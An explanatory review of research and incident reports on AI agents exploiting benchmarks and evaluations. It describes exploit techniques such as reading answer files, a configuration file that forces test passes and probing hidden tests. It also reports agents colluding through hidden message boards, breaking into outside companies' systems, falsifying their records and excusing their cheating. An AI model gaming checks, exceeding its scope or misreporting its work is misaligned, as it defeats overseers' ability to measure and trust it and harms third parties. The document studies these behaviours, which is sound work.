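In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play text games such as Wordle and Sudoku with access to a mock file system. They either put the answer in a file or planted a bug in the game's source code. Software, rather than a model judge, recorded an exploit whenever an agent opened the file or used the bug. In two-player games, agents could also read or edit the opponent's instructions.

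Each run consisted of three games. On average across 12 models, 17.2% of runs contained at least one exploit, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate varied greatly with the kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but used a planted bug in 28% of runs, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs.

These counts are reproducible, but they don't establish intent. The prompt doesn't forbid looking at other files, and an agent might open one out of curiosity. Repetition is stronger evidence of intent, because curiosity could explain opening the answer file once but not opening it again later. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had opened the answer file once almost always did so again.

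*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses data-processing tasks that place grading files near the agent's work, as many public benchmarks do. One task was to find matching records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the folder's contents, found a metadata file with the answers, and copied them in two calls.

Exploitation rates for the 13 models range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, exploited in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, so the gap suggests that this training made it more likely to exploit. But the two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

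The lowest exploit rates don't fit the sample size that Thaman gives. Each family of tasks has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would be 1.7% of a model's steps in that family, yet some published rates for a family are as low as 0.3%. Small differences between models therefore deserve little weight.

### When honest work gets harder

The Reward Hacking Benchmark has standard and hard variants of each step. The hard ones have more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. Every model exploited more often on the hard variants:

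| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Exploitation also rose when agents had to complete several steps in sequence, most sharply when there were five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks on data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm its own work. The fifth step also comes later in a long task, so the task's length and the agent's uncertainty could both contribute to the rise.

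Roth and colleagues varied difficulty in three of their games and found that exploitation rose with it for most models. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks without placing a larger one on a smaller one, but a planted bug allows that move. They made the game harder by adding disks, which also made it longer. A longer game gives a confused model more chances to make the forbidden move by accident, so part of the increase may not be exploitation. They made Wordle harder by reducing the number of guesses, which doesn't create extra chances for accidents.

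On BaitBench, the rate of reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. The rate didn't fall in the task with repeated entities, where looking up the offset remained the easiest way to get a low error.

*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite, with agents passing the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easy. The results probably differ because honest work can't pass an impossible task, so an easier original makes exploitation easier without making honesty more attractive. To exploit the task, an agent still has to pass all the other tests and understand enough of the code to get around the altered one.

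Together, these results are consistent with an agent that tends to take whichever route is easier. This tendency could also help explain the gap between SWE-Marathon and OWE-Bench.

### Ambiguous tasks

Agents may also exploit a test because they can't work out what it requires. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems and let them edit most of the test cases and the testing script. On nine problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers.

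| Agent | Exploitation on 145 clear problems | Exploitation on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 22.2% |

Together, the three agents produced five cases of exploitation in 435 attempts on clear problems and nine in 27 attempts on ambiguous ones. An agent probably writes a valid solution, sees the test reject it, can't tell what is wrong, and copies the expected output from the test file into its code. This kind of exploitation starts as confusion, and a clearer task might have prevented it.

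The experiment doesn't fully separate ambiguity from impossibility, though. On some of the nine problems, the expected answer is arbitrary, so an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding it. Adding the missing rule to the problem statement while keeping the same tests would show how much of the exploitation comes from ambiguity. The percentages are also very uncertain because there are only nine problems.

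The table leaves out what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as code that solves small inputs and returns zero for all large ones. Claude Code wrote these for 20.7% of the clear problems. Counting them as exploitation would raise its exploitation rate on those problems from 2.1% to 22.8%, but some of these solutions were probably honest best efforts under a ten-minute limit.

The researchers later tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the same scaffold. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models exploited less, on both clear and ambiguous problems. Across all developers, exploitation showed no significant trend over time. Stronger models can solve more of these problems honestly, so their exploitation may have moved to harder tasks.

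### What instructions change

Instructions can nearly eliminate exploitation in one setting and barely affect it in another.

| Experiment | Model | Looser instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench*, conflicting contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
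| BaitBench | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| | All seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

On the contest problems, even the loosest prompt told agents not to modify the tests. The strictest also told them to stop if a test was flawed, rather than shape their code to pass it. The agents did face flawed tests, and they could comply by stopping.

BaitBench's warning mentioned leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. It lowered the average reward-hacking rate by 6.2 percentage points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. To comply, agents had to notice that their own method had one of these problems and then accept a worse score, while the rest of their instructions told them never to stop trying to lower the error. A flexible model can also pick up near-duplicates without the agent intending it, and the judges would still count that as reward hacking. The remaining 54.0%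 therefore doesn't measure how often agents deliberately disobeyed.

In the text games, explicitly forbidding exploits lowered the rate of exploitation for all five models tested, but not to zero. Pressure to win had little effect. When Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they lost, Claude and Gemini exploited less often. If exploitation came mainly from a strong drive to win, we would expect the threat to increase it.

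Access controls worked more consistently than warnings. When Thaman restricted which files agents could read, protected the grading files and enforced each step, average exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so most agents did not need the shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests also reduced exploitation to nearly zero, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

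### Agents told to exploit

Researchers can estimate the opportunity to exploit by asking agents to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 1,968 terminal tasks from five collections. They showed each agent the task description but not the verifier's code, and told it to pass without doing the work. At least one agent succeeded on each of 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

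One task required a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed the task by installing empty packages with the right names, running a fake display process, or replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the expected text. Blocking one of these methods would have left the others available.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, let their auditing agent, BenchJack, which runs on Claude Code, read the evaluation code. BenchJack works out how a benchmark computes its scores, looks for weaknesses, and builds an exploit that uses only actions available to an agent during a normal run. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving any tasks, and reported 219 flaws.

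BenchJack exploited SWE-bench Verified with nine lines of code. It added a configuration file that the project's test software loads automatically and the evaluator doesn't remove, and this file changes every test result to a pass. BenchJack also got near-perfect scores on WebArena and OSWorld, even though their graders run outside the browser or desktop that the agent controls. One of WebArena's weaknesses was that agents could access reference answers.

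The share of exploitable Terminal-Bench tasks was 15% in one study and nearly 100% in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from what the attacker knew. An agent that can read the evaluation code may find one exploit that works on every task, while an agent that can't read it has to guess at an exploit for each task.

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the score is the reference program's running time divided by that of the agent's program. An agent that could read the verifier's code made the *reference* program slower and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents that couldn't read the code never tried this in 49 attempts at the task.

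Neither study shows how often agents exploit when nobody asks them to, and neither gives a firm upper limit, because a better attacker could find more exploits. But the gap between their estimates of $o$ affects any estimate of $t$. If an ordinary agent exploited 5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, it would be taking about a third of its opportunities under the lower estimate and about a twentieth under the higher one. The lower estimate is more relevant for an agent that can't read the verifier.

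Both groups then used their attackers to repair the benchmarks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues have one agent attack a verifier, another patch it, and a third check that honest solutions still pass. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the repairs cut a stronger attacker's success rate from 39% to 17%. When the researchers told that attacker about known exploits, the repairs cut its success rate only from 50% to 39%.

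BenchJack's patches blocked nearly all of the original exploits, but a second attack found new exploits on most of the patched benchmarks. Three rounds of repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% on four benchmarks with better designs, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after a round of patches, which Wang, Li and colleagues blame on designs that don't properly separate the agent from the grader.

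*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) starts its rounds of attack and repair from an environment that already separates the agent from the grader. An exploit can then work only through the outputs the agent submits or a flaw in how the grader checks them.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary work?

One objection to planted shortcuts is that they are too easy to notice. A file of answers next to a Wordle game may look like part of the puzzle, and an agent that opens it might never look for answers in a real project.

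An experiment that Prasad and colleagues ran before building BaitBench gives some support for this. They ran five agents on *autoresearch*, an open-source setup in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. No run showed clear cheating, even when the researchers raised the pressure or set unattainable targets. There were few runs, and the agents always had more legitimate changes to try. But autoresearch is closer to ordinary research than BaitBench is, and its result was very different from BaitBench's.

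The exploitation rate also depends partly on how well the researchers hide the shortcut. The text games range from ones where the prompt points out the file containing the answer to ones where that file is encrypted and its key is in another folder. Roth and colleagues found that models exploited the shortcut less often when it was harder to reach.

Nor do the rates agree across experiments. Four models appear in both BaitBench and the text games:

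| Model | BaitBench | Hack-Verifiable Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Four models are too few to rule out a general tendency to exploit, but a model's rate on one of these tests is not a substitute for its rate on the other, let alone its rate in ordinary work.

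Agents also exploit opportunities that researchers didn't plant, so the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. On SWE-bench Pro, agents copied official fixes, and a fix in a project's history can be as easy to find as an answer file in a game. Prasad and colleagues saw something similar on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve a small language model's score on a test. A Claude agent didn't cheat in any of four runs under the usual rules. When they removed four rules against specific kinds of cheating, it cheated in four of five runs, sometimes by training on the test questions.

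## Reports from independent evaluators and incident investigations

METR and AISI test models mainly to measure their capabilities, and they come across cheating in the process. In 2025 they were finding models using tricks within coding tasks. By July 2026, investigators were reconstructing how agents under test had broken into real companies' systems.

### METR's early cases

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a table on the effect of different prompts from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). The model exploited the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 95% when asked to use only methods the designer intended, and 70% when asked not to "reward hack". All the rates are multiples of 5%, so METR may have made only 20 runs per prompt. In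 that case, the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs, and the table shows only that the requests had little effect.

The rate also depended on the task. One problem in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, asks the agent to speed up a training script while keeping the resulting model almost unchanged. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that an agent can skip the training and copy the original model. METR reported that agents exploited this task almost every time. In a separate small comparison of five models, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that OpenAI's o3 showed similar behavior most often, even when told not to.

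Agents continued to attempt exploits at high rates on some tasks in 2026. Rogero quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the task in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, where agents recreate a program without seeing its source code. Exploit attempts on SWE-Marathon were also concentrated in tasks that involve reproducing an existing program. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely used deception or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

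### What GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reveals

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR calculated it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different answers:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
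| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, so comparing them shows roughly where the cheating happened. When cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate drops below one half at around 11 hours, so it fails most runs on the longest tasks. The estimate rises past 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the fitted success rate must then still be above one half on the longest tasks. A large share of the runs on those tasks must therefore have been cheating attempts. Cheating on ten-minute tasks couldn't have raised the estimate this far, because honest failures on the long tasks would have kept it low.

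Discarding the runs with detected attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have contained one. This also explains the very wide interval around 71 hours, since few long tasks remained to constrain the estimate.

It's less clear why the cheating was concentrated there. An agent is less likely to succeed honestly on a long task, which makes a shortcut more attractive, as in the experiments with harder variants. A longer run also gives the agent more time to find a shortcut, and some of the long tasks may have had weaker protection against cheating. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

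METR reported that the detected rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, but its summary doesn't give an overall rate. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish its post, but says it didn't change any conclusions in response. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open and that OpenAI had reported similar incidents itself. It would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. That possibility also makes the low rates for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra harder to interpret.

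### AISI's cyber evaluations

AISI gives models hacking exercises in which they have to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment. The models are supposed to hack, but only within each exercise's scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a model-based monitor to read the trajectories and mark actions that were out of scope or forbidden. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

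Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer, and some tried several methods in one run. More capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to cheat. AISI concludes that cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its capability. The large differences between models on SWE-Marathon fit this conclusion. Rogero also finds that studies conflict on whether more capable models exploit more.

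These exercises may lead agents to overstep more often than other work does. An agent told to break into a machine has to decide which machines are in scope, and if it gets this wrong, it may take the same action as an agent that is deliberately cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, none of the published results includes a successful cheat.

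A configuration mistake made one exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The accident showed how far one agent would go when it couldn't succeed honestly, which adds to planned experiments that measure how often agents cheat on impossible tasks.

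### What models say about their cheating

AISI also asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When they acknowledged the action, they often said it was allowed. We can't tell from a model's answer alone whether it misunderstood the rules or was making an excuse.

The reasoning that models write during a run has similar limits, since it often leaves out the cheating. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating step, because the model controls how much it reasons before each action. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it, which is much better evidence of intent than an answer given afterwards.

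METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* gives a more encouraging result about monitoring a model's reasoning. When a model had to reason in order to use a clue, its written reasoning almost always revealed enough for a monitor to notice. The two findings may be compatible, because looking up an answer takes little thought and a model can do it without mentioning it, while it usually has to work out a complicated exploit in writing. If so, monitors that read reasoning would be best at catching the exploits that took the most search.

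### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the evidence on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other.

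The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a flag. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some could run for days.

1. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours. They also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.
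2. On 9 and 10 July, agents organised large joint projects to make their cheating look legitimate to the grader.
3. On 11 July, hundreds of them switched to attacking Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the grader worked.
4. Early on 12 July, many of the runs stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

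The agents were trying to get a passing score, and by the first night they had already found what they needed. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

The agents were exploiting the benchmark and were also confused about it. They put days of work into getting around an obstacle that didn't exist, much like the terminal agent that built a website in the wrong directory. The attack was still deliberate, but their effort is a poor measure of how well they optimized, since they missed the easiest route to the score.

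Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, so wanting to pass their own tasks doesn't fully explain what they did, either. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could have contributed. The group did things its members probably couldn't have done alone, so tests of single agents may understate how much search a large group can do.

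At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent falsified the record. The cases investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automated grader, not people. Even so, researchers who sort failures by cause rely on such records to show what the agent did.

### Seven hundred out of how many?

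Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them.

Neither figure measures how likely an OpenAI agent is to attack a company. The 90% includes only agents that had already joined a group devoted largely to cheating. The 3.5% includes agents that never found the message board and perhaps many that could solve their tasks honestly. The attackers also read one another's messages and took assignments from one another, so their 700 decisions weren't independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* records that at least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

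The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

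The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to OpenAI's presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Rogero argues that continuing to train them reinforced cooperative cheating. That is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence that runs using the boards earned more reward.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

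After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The prompts presented the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

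The three models reached different conclusions about their targets:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real but part of the exercise | Got into a production database and didn't stop after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then accessed one security company's database |
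| Internal research model (one run) | The internet was a replica, then later that it was real | Broke into a company's application, but stopped once it decided the company was real |

Opus 4.7 harmed a real company, but its case is the closest to plain confusion. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as the company, and the model could reach the company but had trouble reaching the intended target. It almost never questioned whether it had permission. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the runs with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its mistaken belief about the scope seems to have mattered a great deal.

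In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

The revision rests mainly on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. While pursuing the task during the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as a sign of the real internet.

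Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the software. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took the next step towards the attack in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. It abandoned the original plan only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

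If an honest mistake had caused the attack, the model should have become less willing to continue as the mistake became more obvious. Its actions hardly changed even when its stated belief did, so the belief looks more like a convenient justification than the cause of the attack. Anthropic calls the behaviour "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and found no evidence that the model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task.

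The model also does not seem to have been determined to get the flag by any means available. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to keep going. Terminal agents that keep building on an early mistake may be showing a milder version of this.

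The model also acknowledged possible real-world harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see, in 27% of answers compared with 13% normally. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%. Anthropic later tested one kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run, and the model's written reasoning misled it into accepting that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

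The internal research model stopped its attack, which Anthropic cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack.

### From incidents to rates

In most of these cases, the agent couldn't complete its task as intended. AISI's exercise and many of the ExploitGym tasks had no solution. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model had trouble reaching their intended targets. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In *ImpossibleBench*, some models exploited far less when they could stop and ask for help, so giving agents a way to give up might have prevented some of these cases.

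These cases prove that current agents can attack outside systems during an ordinary evaluation, and a single case would have been enough. But investigators looked at these runs because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how many other agents met a broken task and quietly gave up.

Anthropic's first review gives a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how likely a model is to attack when it can, because most of those runs may never have had an open route to the internet. The review also missed some transcripts, and with them the fourth incident. A later automated search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found nothing else as serious.

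The rate is very different when every run offers the opportunity. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Before taking such an action, the models always said that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so they might behave differently against real systems.

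According to Transformer, OpenAI estimated that in about one in 400 ordinary coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol does something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI based the estimate on replaying real requests from its employees with the new model. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce that found severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight in nearly 2% of real coding transcripts. Both figures include conduct unrelated to a score, such as uploading private data to an unapproved service.

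## What the counts imply about how hard agents optimize

An agent can select strongly for a high score and still fail because it is wrong about which actions will earn one. So the fact that reviewers find ordinary mistakes behind most failed runs doesn't mean that current agents optimize weakly.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a standard formula for a policy that pursues a reward while staying close to a base policy $\pi_0$. We can adapt it to an agent that acts on its own estimate $\hat r(a)$ of what each action $a$ will score:

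$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\tau}$$

The smaller $\tau$ is, the harder the agent optimizes. In the invented date-library task, suppose the base policy is equally likely to edit the live file or the old copy, and the agent wrongly expects editing the old copy to score one point more. It then edits the old copy 73% of the time with $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% of the time with $\tau = 0.2$. Optimizing harder makes this agent fail more often, and all of these failures are confusion.

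Agents' habit of skipping quick checks is better evidence of weak search, but overconfidence could explain it too. An agent that is 99.9% sure it is in the right directory has little reason to use a step to check.

### Opportunity, discovery and use

Counting exploits doesn't settle the question either. The exploit rate depends on $o$, the share of tasks with an exploit within reach, and on how often the agent takes the opportunity. To take it, the agent has to discover the exploit (probability $d$) and then choose to use it (probability $u$):

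$$r = o \times d \times u$$

Two invented agents show the problem:

| Agent | Opportunity | Discovery | Use | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor searcher that uses every exploit it finds | 0.16 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| Good searcher that usually declines | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6% |

The good searcher finds five times as many exploits as the other agent but declines to use most of them, so both have the same exploitation rate. If someone changed the good searcher's instructions or training so that it used every exploit it found, its rate would rise to 8%. The same change would not affect the other agent, which already uses every exploit it finds.

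Even $o$ is uncertain. The table's 0.16 is the share of terminal tasks that attackers could exploit in the audit by Zhong and colleagues. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports a later count of 22%, apparently from the same audit.

We can't tell from an honest run which factor kept the agent honest. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents must match telecom records that belong to the same customer. In one run that passed, the agent built a matching program from the data it was given. In another that passed, it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. The agent in the first run may have declined the shortcut or never looked for one.

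Repeating a task can distinguish how often agents find an exploit from how often they use one they have found. If both invented agents remember what they find, the poor searcher will exploit the same task every time after its first exploit, while the good searcher will do so one time in five. In Roth and colleagues' series of games, models often needed several games to find the exploit but almost always used it again afterward, which looks like the poor searcher's pattern.

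However, the same pattern would appear if an agent declined to use the exploit throughout most series and used it throughout the rest. Two other models never used the exploit in this setup, so their results don't show whether they failed to find it or declined to use it.

Telling the agent where a planted exploit is would leave only $u$ to vary. Instructing it to cheat brings $u$ close to one. But an agent may treat an exploit it is told about differently from one it finds itself.

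The formula also assumes that an agent can attempt an exploit only if one exists. But on *SWE-Marathon*, none of the submitted bypasses earned any reward, so to apply the formula to attempts, $o$ has to include routes that only look as if they might work.

### A yardstick for selection

Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a sense of scale for optimization. It draws $n$ outputs from a base policy and keeps the one that scores highest. The usual measure of how far this moves the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where $q$ is the new policy and $p$ is the base policy:

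$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 1.2 nats for $n = 8$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Many papers had treated this expression as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible answers and each is equally likely, even perfect selection can do no more than double the probability of the better one. The divergence then never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The expression is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up twice.

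Now suppose a base agent writes a special case for the test in 1% of its runs, and that this always gets the highest score. Best-of-8 would select the special case 7.7% of the time. Selecting it half the time would require best-of-69, which diverges from the base agent by at most 3.2 nats. So if training alone had raised an agent's exploit rate from 1% to 50%, it would have changed that one behaviour about as much as best-of-69 does.

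But the yardstick doesn't measure how hard a reasoning agent searches, because best-of-$n$ samples are independent, whereas an agent uses each result to choose its next action. Suppose a hidden setting has 1,024 possible values and the agent can ask yes-or-no questions about it. The agent can find the value in ten questions by halving the possibilities each time, while ten random guesses would find it about 1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol searched adaptively in one of METR's tasks by using intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

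Nor does the yardstick measure training well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller "proxy" reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against the proxies, either with best-of-$n$ or with reinforcement learning. They fitted the true score as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ (here a distance, not the probability of discovery):

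$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d)$$

In both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning, the true score first rises and then falls as the model exploits errors in the proxy, but reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to produce this pattern. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$ in best-of-$n$ and with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same difference.

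Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score. For an agent with a pass-or-fail verifier, though, the proxy score is the pass rate, which includes both honest passes and exploits.

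### Failures as a hot mess

Researchers have drawn two lessons from the evidence on how models fail. One is that failures become less consistent as tasks get longer, and so look less like the pursuit of any goal. The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal consistently and called the alternative a "hot mess". He and four colleagues then tested the idea on real models in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

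They ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time. A value near 1 means its mistakes differ from run to run and nearly cancel out on average.

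On SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests each run passed and compared the results with a perfect set of passes. If the agent passes test $j$ in a fraction $p_j$ of its runs, the measure becomes

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}$$

Suppose a task has two tests. An agent that always passes one and always fails the other has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

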